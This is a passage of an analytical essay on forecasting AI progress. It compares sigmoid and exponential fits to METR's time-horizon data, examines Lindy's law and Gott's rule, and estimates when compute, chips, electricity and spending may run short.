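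This kind of damping could occur in sales of a new product. The first buyers may behave quite differently from the majority, in which case early sales don't indicate when the majority will stop buying. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an epidemic in a population split into two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%. They ran the simulation under two sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation, and the case counts were the same for 18 days before diverging widely.

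Sigmoid fits to early data tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production while production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 used a logistic model and machine learning to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. They add that the estimate may be too high if damping is strong early on and then eases.

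### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make the most detailed case that METR's own data are compatible with a plateau. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, took 15 models that had set records when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted this curve to the horizons:

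h = γ · σ(δ1 · D + δ2), with σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x)

Here D is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ1 and δ2 set the steepness and timing. The estimated inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper's release. The paper's stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and it called continued exponential growth "a plausible viewpoint".

Since the inflection point lies at half the ceiling, its date gives a rough idea of how high the plateau would be. On METR's older task suite, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had 109. A curve with its inflection point between them levels off at around 200 minutes.

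Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the fitted and measured horizons. Three of the five multiply a curve for the underlying "base" model by a curve for its reasoning ability. The square root of each error gives the size of a typical miss:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
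| Base sigmoid × reasoning sigmoid | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base spline × reasoning spline (flexible curves) | 512 | 23 |
| Base exponential × reasoning exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

The table can't be used to rank the shapes because, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison isn't fair. The single sigmoid has the lowest error, but they chose its parameters to minimise that error. METR's exponential minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon, and the three products maximise the likelihood of the models' results on individual tasks. The product of exponentials in the last row shows how much this difference matters. With the contribution of reasoning set to zero, it becomes a single exponential like METR's, so it could have matched METR's error of 340 if they had fitted it for that purpose. Its error is instead more than eight times as large.

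Measuring the error in minutes also gives the newest models almost all the influence on the fit. A curve that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while one that gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of about two seconds adds only about 4, despite being wrong by a factor of 60. A sigmoid with a midpoint in June 2025 and a ceiling near 200 minutes can fit the recent models closely and still give GPT-4 a horizon of less than a minute, when METR estimated 5.4 minutes.

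A logarithmic scale suits these data better because the measurement errors are proportional to the estimates. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so the model with the most influence on the curve also had the widest uncertainty in minutes. *How to game the METR plot* also points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. The apparent bend depends heavily on those 14 tasks.

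The proportional growth rate on a logistic curve can only fall, but METR's doubling times get shorter when measured from later starting dates. Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scale doesn't support a slowdown in 2025 either, because most of the harder climb from 30 minutes to 5 hours took place that year.

The paper's last major weakness, which METR's trend line shares, is that Ge and colleagues tested their curves on the same 15 models they used to fit them. They say the small number of models made this unavoidable. A sigmoid has three adjustable numbers and an exponential only two, so a closer fit to past data is weak evidence that the sigmoid will predict better.

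### METR's case against logistic fits

METR does not fit a logistic curve to its trend because it has seen no sign that growth in the horizon is slowing, and because small differences in data from only the early part of the curve can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

The absence of a slowdown is a weak reason to reject a logistic curve. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours would fit time horizons of a few hours about as well as an exponential does, so METR is wrong to call the logistic "a poor fit". METR's point about asymptotes is much stronger, because too many different logistic curves fit the data. The dispute itself is an example. According to Ge and colleagues, METR's original paper described a sigmoid fit with an inflection point far in the future. When Ge and colleagues added a few more models and measured the error differently, they got an inflection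 point in the past.

But if the data can't locate a ceiling, they also can't rule out a nearby one. METR's straight line on a logarithmic chart is good evidence about the growth rate up to now, but little evidence against a ceiling a few doublings above the latest model.

### The curve and the models that came after it

When Ge and colleagues released their paper on February 9, 2026, one model's estimate was already well above the sigmoid's implied ceiling of about 200 minutes. METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on December 19, 2025. The interval around that estimate reached down to 110 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the curve.

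Claude Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. METR added the model to its chart on February 20, and even the lower end of the model's interval was 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes. The newer task suite tends to give recent models longer horizons, but raising the whole sigmoid by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose, would still put its ceiling at about 310 minutes. The best horizon has kept growing since then. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

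In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives this fit first place in a mock hall of fame for wrongly identified sigmoids. Second place goes to forecasters who predicted each year that solar power installations would level off, and third to United Nations projections in which the fall in birth rates soon slows. Alexander picked these cases because they were wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. But this fit did err in the direction that Modis and Sandberg and colleagues had warned about, placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling too low.

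The paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position*. Its title, originally a question, now states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The abstract still puts the inflection point in the past. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and the sigmoid's failure supports that call.

### Successive techniques as stacked S-curves

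Ge and colleagues have a better argument in their account of how a series of S-curves can look like an exponential. Developers first train a base model on large amounts of text and, since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, have also trained it to reason. Ge and colleagues suggest that progress in base models slowed as scaling became too expensive, and that rapid gains in reasoning then hid the slowdown. Their formula is

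h = γ1 · b · (1 + γ2 · r)

where b is the strength of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. Both follow sigmoids over time, and γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. In the fitted version, the base curve has its inflection point on November 21, 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview came out. The reasoning curve has its inflection point on June 6, 2026, which was still four months away when the paper came out.

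Ge and colleagues multiply the two curves because reasoning is of little use without a good base model and makes a good one much more capable. If each new technique instead added a fixed number of hours to the horizon, growth would be linear, and exponential growth would require each technique to add more than the last. If each technique multiplies the horizon by ten, growth stays exponential as long as equally good techniques keep arriving at a steady rate. They call the multiplication plausible and say that much work remains to confirm it.

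Their theorem concerns k sigmoids multiplied together, with inflection points spaced evenly at a distance α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each sigmoid contributes a rate close to 1 while it is well below its inflection point and close to 0 once it has flattened. At first all k curves are growing and the product grows roughly like e^(kx). Each time one flattens, the total rate drops by about 1. Between the first and last inflection points, the product is roughly

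f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

After the last inflection point, it is stuck between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum itself.

If the product of five curves starts with a doubling time of 4 months, the doubling time lengthens to about 5 months after the first curve flattens, then to 6.7, 10 and 20 months as the next three flatten, and growth stops when the last one does. For most of that period, a forecaster with noisy data could easily mistake the product for an exponential. The data would not reveal how many curves had yet to flatten, so the forecaster could not tell whether the next one to do so would be the last.

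The theorem assumes a fixed set of techniques, so the doubling time can only get longer, but METR's estimates of it got shorter. On this account, new techniques must have arrived, or existing ones must have started contributing more, fast enough to outweigh any slowdown in the old ones. Reasoning could have done this, because in the fitted formula it contributes nothing until developers start training models for it. That would fit Epoch AI's finding of a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by faster growth.

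The two-part curve's forecast was better than the single sigmoid's but still too low. Ge and colleagues expected the curve to stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon had doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about six hours by then. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so the base and reasoning curves together could raise the horizon at most fourfold from there, to about 24 hours. That is less than a working week of about 40 hours. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is rough because its result comes from a newer set of tasks, but the two-part curve was also too low for much earlier results. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February, months before the curve was due to reach six, and METR's long-run exponential was too low by the same amount.

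The two-part curve could easily be made to fit the data again by moving the reasoning curve's inflection point to a later date or adding a third technique. But someone could make such changes after every surprise, and a model that can be adjusted to fit any history cannot predict when growth will stop. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that curve fitting cannot answer whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, and they leave that question to people who know the field.

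They also describe METR's extrapolation as an implicit prediction that breakthroughs will continue. Modis has a good answer to this kind of objection. When marketers asked him how his forecast would change if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened during the period covered by the data. They always said it had happened many times, so he told them that the forecast already allowed for it. Similarly, the AI trend since 2019 includes the effects of new techniques introduced in those years. Extending the trend assumes that new techniques will keep arriving at a similar rate, and predicting a plateau assumes that they will stop or become less effective.

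How much confidence the past rate deserves depends on how one counts the components of progress. If there are only two, base models and reasoning, there has been only one transition between components, which is not enough to estimate a rate. Ge and colleagues note that each component could be split further, into parts such as data, training methods and network design. Extrapolation would be safer if progress came from dozens of small improvements, because they would arrive more regularly. If there were only two or three large ones, growth could stop as soon as the next one failed to appear.

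Results from later models contradict both the June 2025 inflection point and the claim that the data do not support exponential growth. The paper's more modest claim holds up well: data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued growth, and exponential growth that depends on successive techniques lasts only as long as new ones arrive.

Forecasts that growth will accelerate have the same problem. An AI system that could do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so METR sees a good argument that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially. Almost nothing is known about how much faster. One well-known forecasting model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing that parameter alone moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

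Sandberg and colleagues recommend estimating the ceiling from information outside the curve, such as the size of the population in an epidemic. By one rule of thumb, a sigmoid forecast becomes reliable once growth has passed a third of its ceiling, but they would trust it only where independent evidence has established the ceiling. Knowing the growth rate also helps. In one test, they repeatedly took five noisy measurements from before the inflection point of a curve whose ceiling was 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also estimated the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it, although individual estimates still varied widely. AI has no known equivalent of the population size, but the supply of chips, electricity, money and data may indicate how long growth can continue at its present pace.

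## Predicting how long a trend lasts from its past

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that someone who knows nothing about chips, electricity or training data can still make a default forecast of how long AI progress will last, based on roughly how long it has lasted so far. He would rather model the process, and he notes that people who do expect AI companies to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. For readers who don't trust those models, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. Most people date the era of scaling from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. He put the chance that the trend would end within two more years at 22%.

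Alexander explains the idea with two geysers. Signs beside them say that the first last erupted 100,000 years ago and the second ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt within the hour, but not the first. The rule behind Alexander's 22% gives the second an 86% chance of erupting in that hour and the first a chance of about one in 900 million.

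### Where the 22% comes from

The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the rule in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He had thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that since there was nothing special about the date of his visit, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If it did, the Wall would stand for between a third of its current age and three times that age longer, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

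The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose a trend has lasted a years and will last T years in total. If today is a random moment in its life, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within t more years if T is less than a + t, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + t). The chance of that is

P(ends within t years) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

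A trend that has lasted seven years has a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending within two more. The chance that a trend ends within a further period equal to its current age is one half, so the median remaining life of this trend is seven years.

Alexander also writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", which is wrong if the average is a mean. If the trend has already lasted a years, the chance that it is still running after t more years is a/(a + t), and the mean remaining life is the area under that curve. The area up to time t is a · ln((a + t)/a), which grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. Capping the trend's total length at 100 years gives a mean of 19 more years, and capping it at 1,000 years gives 35.

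The slip matters because a finite mean requires a different distribution. Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, uses the Pareto family, in which a trend of age a has a probability of (a/(a + t))^c of lasting another t years. Gott's rule is the case c = 1, and the mean is finite only if c is greater than 1. For the mean remaining life to equal the trend's age, c has to be 2. The chance that a seven-year trend ends within two years is then 40%, and its median remaining life is only 2.9 years. Alexander's 22% follows from c = 1, where the median remaining life equals the trend's age.

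### When the trend began

The formula's only input is the trend's age, which people can reasonably disagree about. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start. A third possible start is September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. In the table, the first two ages are as of May 2026 and the third is as of December 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age | Ends within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
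|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 13% | 22% | 42% |
| September 2024 | 2¼ years | 31% | 47% | 69% |

Growth has a 70% chance of outlasting a three-year institutional lag if we count from 2019, and a 43% chance if we count from the first reasoning models.

Alexander's wording supports the later date. He says that the median time until a mysterious trend "changes shape" should equal the time since it last did so, and Epoch AI found that the growth of AI capability sped up when reasoning models arrived. The rule doesn't predict the direction of the next change, so the 47% is the chance of some change in the trend within two years, which could be a plateau or another acceleration.

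### The random moment

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, thought the rule had to be wrong as soon as he read about it in *The New Yorker*. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) argues that the error lies in basing a forecast on the randomness of the visit. If a traveller comes across a wall and has no idea when it went up, every way of dividing its life into past and future is equally likely. But Gott knew that the Wall was eight years old. Once the age is known, the only valid step is to start from one's prior beliefs about how long such walls last and rule out every duration shorter than eight years, and the randomness of the visit adds no further information.

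Caves then works out that Gott's formula is right only for someone who already believes that the chance of a thing lasting at least T years is proportional to 1/T. Its yearly risk of ending is then always one divided by its age. This belief is reasonable only about something with no identifiable time scale. Human life has one, yet the rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

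There is a better foundation for the rule, which doesn't involve a random visit. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that older things can have longer futures even if age does nothing to strengthen them, as long as nobody knows how fragile they were to begin with. Suppose a trend has the same risk λ of ending in every year, and all values of λ seem equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving a years is e^(−λa), so the longer the trend lasts, the less believable the high values become. Averaging over the values that remain plausible, the chance that it survives another t years is

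∫ a · e^(−λa) · e^(−λt) dλ = a/(a + t)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is exactly Gott's rule. Seven years of growth is evidence that whatever could end it doesn't strike very often. Ord finds that the effect can appear even when the risk rises with age, provided its size is uncertain. If the risk is known, the effect disappears. Physicists know the decay rate of an excited atom, for instance, so an atom that has lasted 15 minutes is no safer than a fresh one.

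### Old dogs and new presidents

Gott accepts that better information gives better forecasts. His main reply to Caves, in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007), is that he never claimed there was no time scale, only that he didn't know what it was. His example of using extra information is Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the *Nature* paper came out. The rule gave a 95% chance that Clinton would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days, and using the constitution and past rates of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper came out.

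Gott reports that the rule has passed several tests. By 2003, the outcome was settled for 312 of the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day of publication, assuming that nobody would stay in office past the age of 100. The 95% interval held for 295 of the 312, or 94.6%. Of the 44 New York plays running at the time of publication, 40 had closed, and the interval held for all 40.

These tests are much easier to pass than they look. The interval runs from 1/39 of the trend's present age to 39 times it, so the upper end is about 1,500 times the lower end. For a seven-year-old trend, that is nine weeks to 273 years. A rule could pass these tests and still be badly wrong about the next two years, the period that matters to a legislature.

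For a harder test, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by members of his department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age, and he gave Gott odds of two to one, although the chances are even under Gott's rule. Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs in a group are "special by definition". His point about statistics is fair, but in making it he concedes most of Caves's argument. The rule can be right on average over things of different ages and still fail for one that is old for its kind, and nobody knows whether seven years is old for a trend in AI.

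Even crude knowledge can give a better forecast than the rule. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves revisits Gott's 1996 forecast about the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Treating all the teams in the league as equally good gives 26%. They won in 2005. One result proves little, but the second method at least uses the fact that some team wins every year.

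In AI, the equivalent knowledge would be how much money, computing power and data remain. Alexander argues that people who expect AI to level off soon should show their figures for data centres and algorithmic progress if they have a model of the process, and accept Lindy's law if they treat AI as a black box. This is reasonable, but it also applies to people who are confident that growth will continue. Lindy's law gives a 50% chance that the trend ends before the middle of 2033. Seven more years at METR's long-run pace would be 13 doublings, but the law also gives nearly a one-in-eight chance that growth stops within a year.

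### Trends that attract attention

Gott himself would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see its first day. The same worry applies to AI. People ask how long its growth will last because progress has become fast and important, so the timing of the question isn't random.

If attention follows the size of the gains, the rule could be too optimistic about how much growth is left. Monthly gains on a logistic curve are largest at the inflection point, so more people would be writing about the trend around its midpoint than near its start. A defender of the rule could answer that people started paying attention when AI became useful to them, and that the level at which a system becomes useful has no obvious connection to the level at which progress stops. In that case, the timing of public interest would not help predict the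 ceiling. It is hard to tell which account is more accurate until the trend ends.

### Solar panels, birth rates and processors

Alexander's examples of experts predicting a plateau too early include solar power and falling birth rates. The solar forecasts came from the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook*. In the charts that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, installations kept growing at about the same rate throughout. Birth rates also kept falling after each new United Nations projection, although Alexander thinks the fall may have ended in South Korea last year. In both cases, a forecaster who knew only how long the trend had lasted would have done better than the experts.

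The rule does worse on trends that stopped. The airspeed record had been climbing for about 70 years when an American spy plane, the SR-71, reached roughly 3,500 km/h in 1976. The rule would have given a 3% chance of the climb ending within two years, but nobody has broken the record since. Alexander thinks an engineer could have worked out the limit of the engines in advance, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next kind of engine.

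Processor clock speeds, which set how many steps a chip takes per second, doubled about every three years between 1974 and 2004, from 2 megahertz in Intel's 8080 to 3,800 megahertz in its fastest Pentium 4. Over the next two decades, the top speed of Intel's desktop chips rose by only about 60%. Engineers knew that the earlier gains had come from shrinking transistors, which let them lower the voltage in proportion, so a chip could run faster without getting hotter. By the mid-2000s, the transistors leaked so much current that the voltage could hardly go any lower, and heat ended the rapid rise in speed.

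Exponential growth in chips' clock speed ended in 2004, but the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially for many more years, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to build several processors side by side. A forecast of when "AI progress" will end is ambiguous in the same way, because one technique can stall while another keeps the overall measure rising.

None of these endings refutes the rule, because it gave each trend a small chance of stopping in the year it did. Learning how often trends end requires a large set of them, including those that continued, and forecasts made using only information available at the time.

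### Forecasts for 53 technologies

Ge and colleagues ask AI forecasters to check, as new data arrive, which models predicted progress best. Economists have already done this for other technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of chemicals. For each past year, they estimated the rate of improvement from the previous five yearly changes and extended it by up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

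Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a shock, m the number of past changes used and τ the number of years ahead, the average squared error should be

K² · ((m − 1)/(m − 3)) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from the accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m comes from misjudging the rate of improvement. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good years tend to follow good years. With a correction for that, the model predicted how errors grew over the whole 20 years.

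The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. For forecasts of that price, the corrected formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.6 after five years and 2.8 after seventeen. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013 at about 5%. Across all the technologies, the forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted. Some trends did break. The cost of building coal plants, for example, fell for decades and then started rising around 1980. But such breaks were not common or large enough to make extrapolation useless.

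Farmer and Lafond's study is the best evidence that technological trends tend to persist, though it probably overstates how persistent they are. It started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the full period, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave nuclear power out. Most of the remaining technologies also improved by less than 10% a year, and those that improved faster were less predictable. The fastest, DNA sequencing, fell in cost by more than half each year and had the largest shocks. METR's time horizon grows faster than that, and it measures capability rather than cost.

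*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested whether knowing something about what drives a technology improves forecasts. It compared extrapolating costs over time with using Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units produced so far. Wright's law did only slightly better, and when one method was far off, the other usually was too, in the same direction. Production is only one possible driver, so a fuller model of AI might do better, but its builders would need to show that on past data.

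### How AI forecasts have turned out

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they based each forecast on more past yearly changes, from 4 up to 16. In one AI study, however, a longer history made the forecast worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a single capability score for each model from its results on many tests, then extrapolates the trend in those scores since 2023. This method would have underestimated progress over the latest year. Adding the sparser data from 2019 to 2023 lowered the estimated growth rate and made the underestimate larger.

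People have also underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 with professional forecasters. Among other things, they predicted the best score a model would reach by June 2022 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. They put most of their probability between 44% and 57%, but the best score was above 67%. Their forecasts were too low again in a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts underestimated progress by even more.

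Slow trends have also ended without warning. Scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Under Lindy's law, this four-year trend would have had an 80% chance of lasting at least another year, but OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% in December 2024.

Ajeya Cotra's January forecast shows how hard it is to correct for this. She predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, higher than the little under 20 hours implied by METR's long-run trend, because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours. Seven weeks later she judged the forecast much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, with ten months left in the year. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

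By November, the best model could do tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. That was well above her January median and well below her March guess, although METR's tasks had changed in the meantime. Extrapolating from METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 would have given about 40 hours by the end of the year.

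## When compute, money, power and data could run short

METR's 131-day doubling time turned out to be a good guide to the end of 2026, but it doesn't explain the trend. Much of the trend is due to compute, which the developers of the largest models have increased four- or fivefold each year. Another five years at that rate would take at least a thousand times today's amount, and someone would have to supply the chips, electricity, money and data.

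### Scaling laws contain no dates

Developers keep buying compute because of scaling laws. A typical one has the form

L = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are fitted constants. The exponent is small. If α is 0.05, to take an illustrative value, ten times the compute removes only 11% of the removable error, and halving that error takes about a million times the compute. Steady gains therefore require compute to keep multiplying.

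Time doesn't appear in the scaling-law formula, so the formula alone doesn't predict exponential progress, though people often say it does. Progress over time depends on how fast compute, C, grows. If compute grows fivefold every year, the removable error falls by about 8% every year. If developers add the same amount of compute each year, the error falls by 3% in the first year and by 0.5% in the tenth. The decade of results that Amodei cites is good evidence that more compute would help, but it has no bearing on whether anyone will be able to buy it.

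Lower error also has to turn into useful work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examined two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models of different sizes within a family share the same methods, so they differ mostly in compute. The 50% time horizon grew roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.45. At that rate, ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer, and doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times the compute.

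The line held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. Part of the levelling may have come from Meta training every size of Llama on the same body of text. The evidence is limited, since it covers only two model families and the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, adds that scaling laws have predicted well over limited ranges but have also broken down in some cases.

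### The time to a limit

Suppose an input can grow to some multiple of today's level, its "room", before it hits a limit, and that it multiplies by g each year. The time until it gets there is

t = ln(room) / ln(g)

| Yearly growth | Tenfold room | Hundredfold room | Thousandfold room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
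| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |

Bartlett's rule about the bottles can also be stated in years instead of doublings. If an input triples annually, misjudging its limit by a factor of ten shifts the date it is reached by 2.1 years. That is a small error for a forecast of this kind, but it may be most of the time a legislature needs to act.

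### The largest training runs

Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, and most of that growth came from higher spending. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last decade, hardware performance per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year and investment grew 2.5-fold, which together increased compute nearly fourfold a year. Spending accounts for about 70% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. For the leading language models, Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

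In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, after considering limits on electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the unavoidable delays as data move through a very large system). Such a run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year from that date, it would reach this level in 3.7 years; at fourfold growth, it would take 4.3 years. Both rates lead to 2029. It is hard to tell from outside whether developers are still on that path, because most of them have stopped disclosing enough to estimate how much compute they use.

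Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a follow-up report commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, still argued that scaling was likely to continue through 2030 despite "requiring unprecedented infrastructure". The full version, *AI in 2030*, named the most credible reasons the trend might break: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, or AI automating much of its own research, which could speed growth up rather than slow it.

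Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) points out that the leading companies have increased their computing power partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the compute in operation, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half.

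The two companies' compute can't outgrow the world's stock indefinitely, because their share can't exceed 100%. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. More recent figures imply less time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the world's stock grew at that rate too, the two companies would be using all of it after 3.4 years, in the first half of 2029. Their share will stop rising before it reaches 100%, because Google, Meta and other buyers want chips too. Once it stops, the two companies' compute can grow no faster than the supply.

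Epoch AI describes the growth of compute as unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon", though it does not expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies can keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute and chips will still improve. The report from eight months earlier had called the same growth feasible to 2030. The two claims are barely compatible, because a trend can be technically feasible and still require an unprecedented economy.

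### Chips and building sites

Chips are already scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an informal estimate that the world's chips can process three to four times as many tokens (word fragments) each year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May. If the limit is reached when developers can't get all the chips they are willing to pay for, they reached it in 2026.

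Growth in new computing capacity has slowed but is still exponential. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip arrived, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but can't distinguish them from chance or from a lull between two generations of chips. Supply can also jump, as it did when Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. Memory could be the tighter constraint. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024.

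Since August 2024, the record for computing power in one data center has doubled every seven months. In Epoch AI's list from June 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was to set a record in July, with computing power equal to 1.1 million H100 chips. The next planned record on the list is 2 million in October 2027, followed by 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Going from 1.1 to 3.7 million in 18 months means doubling every ten months, so the planned records would fall somewhat behind the trend. But the list is incomplete, and even after Epoch AI enlarged the database in September, it covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

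### Electricity

In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the July figure at "tens of gigawatts", comparable to New York state. The record for power at a single site doubles every ten months. The record for computing power grows faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

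In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest AI system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if the power needs of the largest systems kept doubling every year. The Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 1.1 gigawatts in the spring of 2026, when it was the largest. At the current pace, the largest site would reach 9 gigawatts by late 2028, more than a year earlier than projected.

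There is no agreed ceiling for AI's total electricity use, so any estimate of when AI would reach it depends on assumptions. If AI uses 30 gigawatts in mid-2026 and that figure doubles every year, as the power needs of the leading systems did from 2019 to 2025, the total would pass 156 gigawatts by the end of 2028. McKinsey projects that level of data-center demand for 2030. In mid-2030 the total would pass 500 gigawatts, a little more than the United States uses on average. Limited power would therefore have to slow the trend before the end of the decade, unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far.

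Local limits come sooner. A data center needs a large grid connection, permits and neighbours who accept it. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Delays have also begun to appear in company accounts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. The cut was only 3%, but it happened even though the money was available.

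### Running out of text

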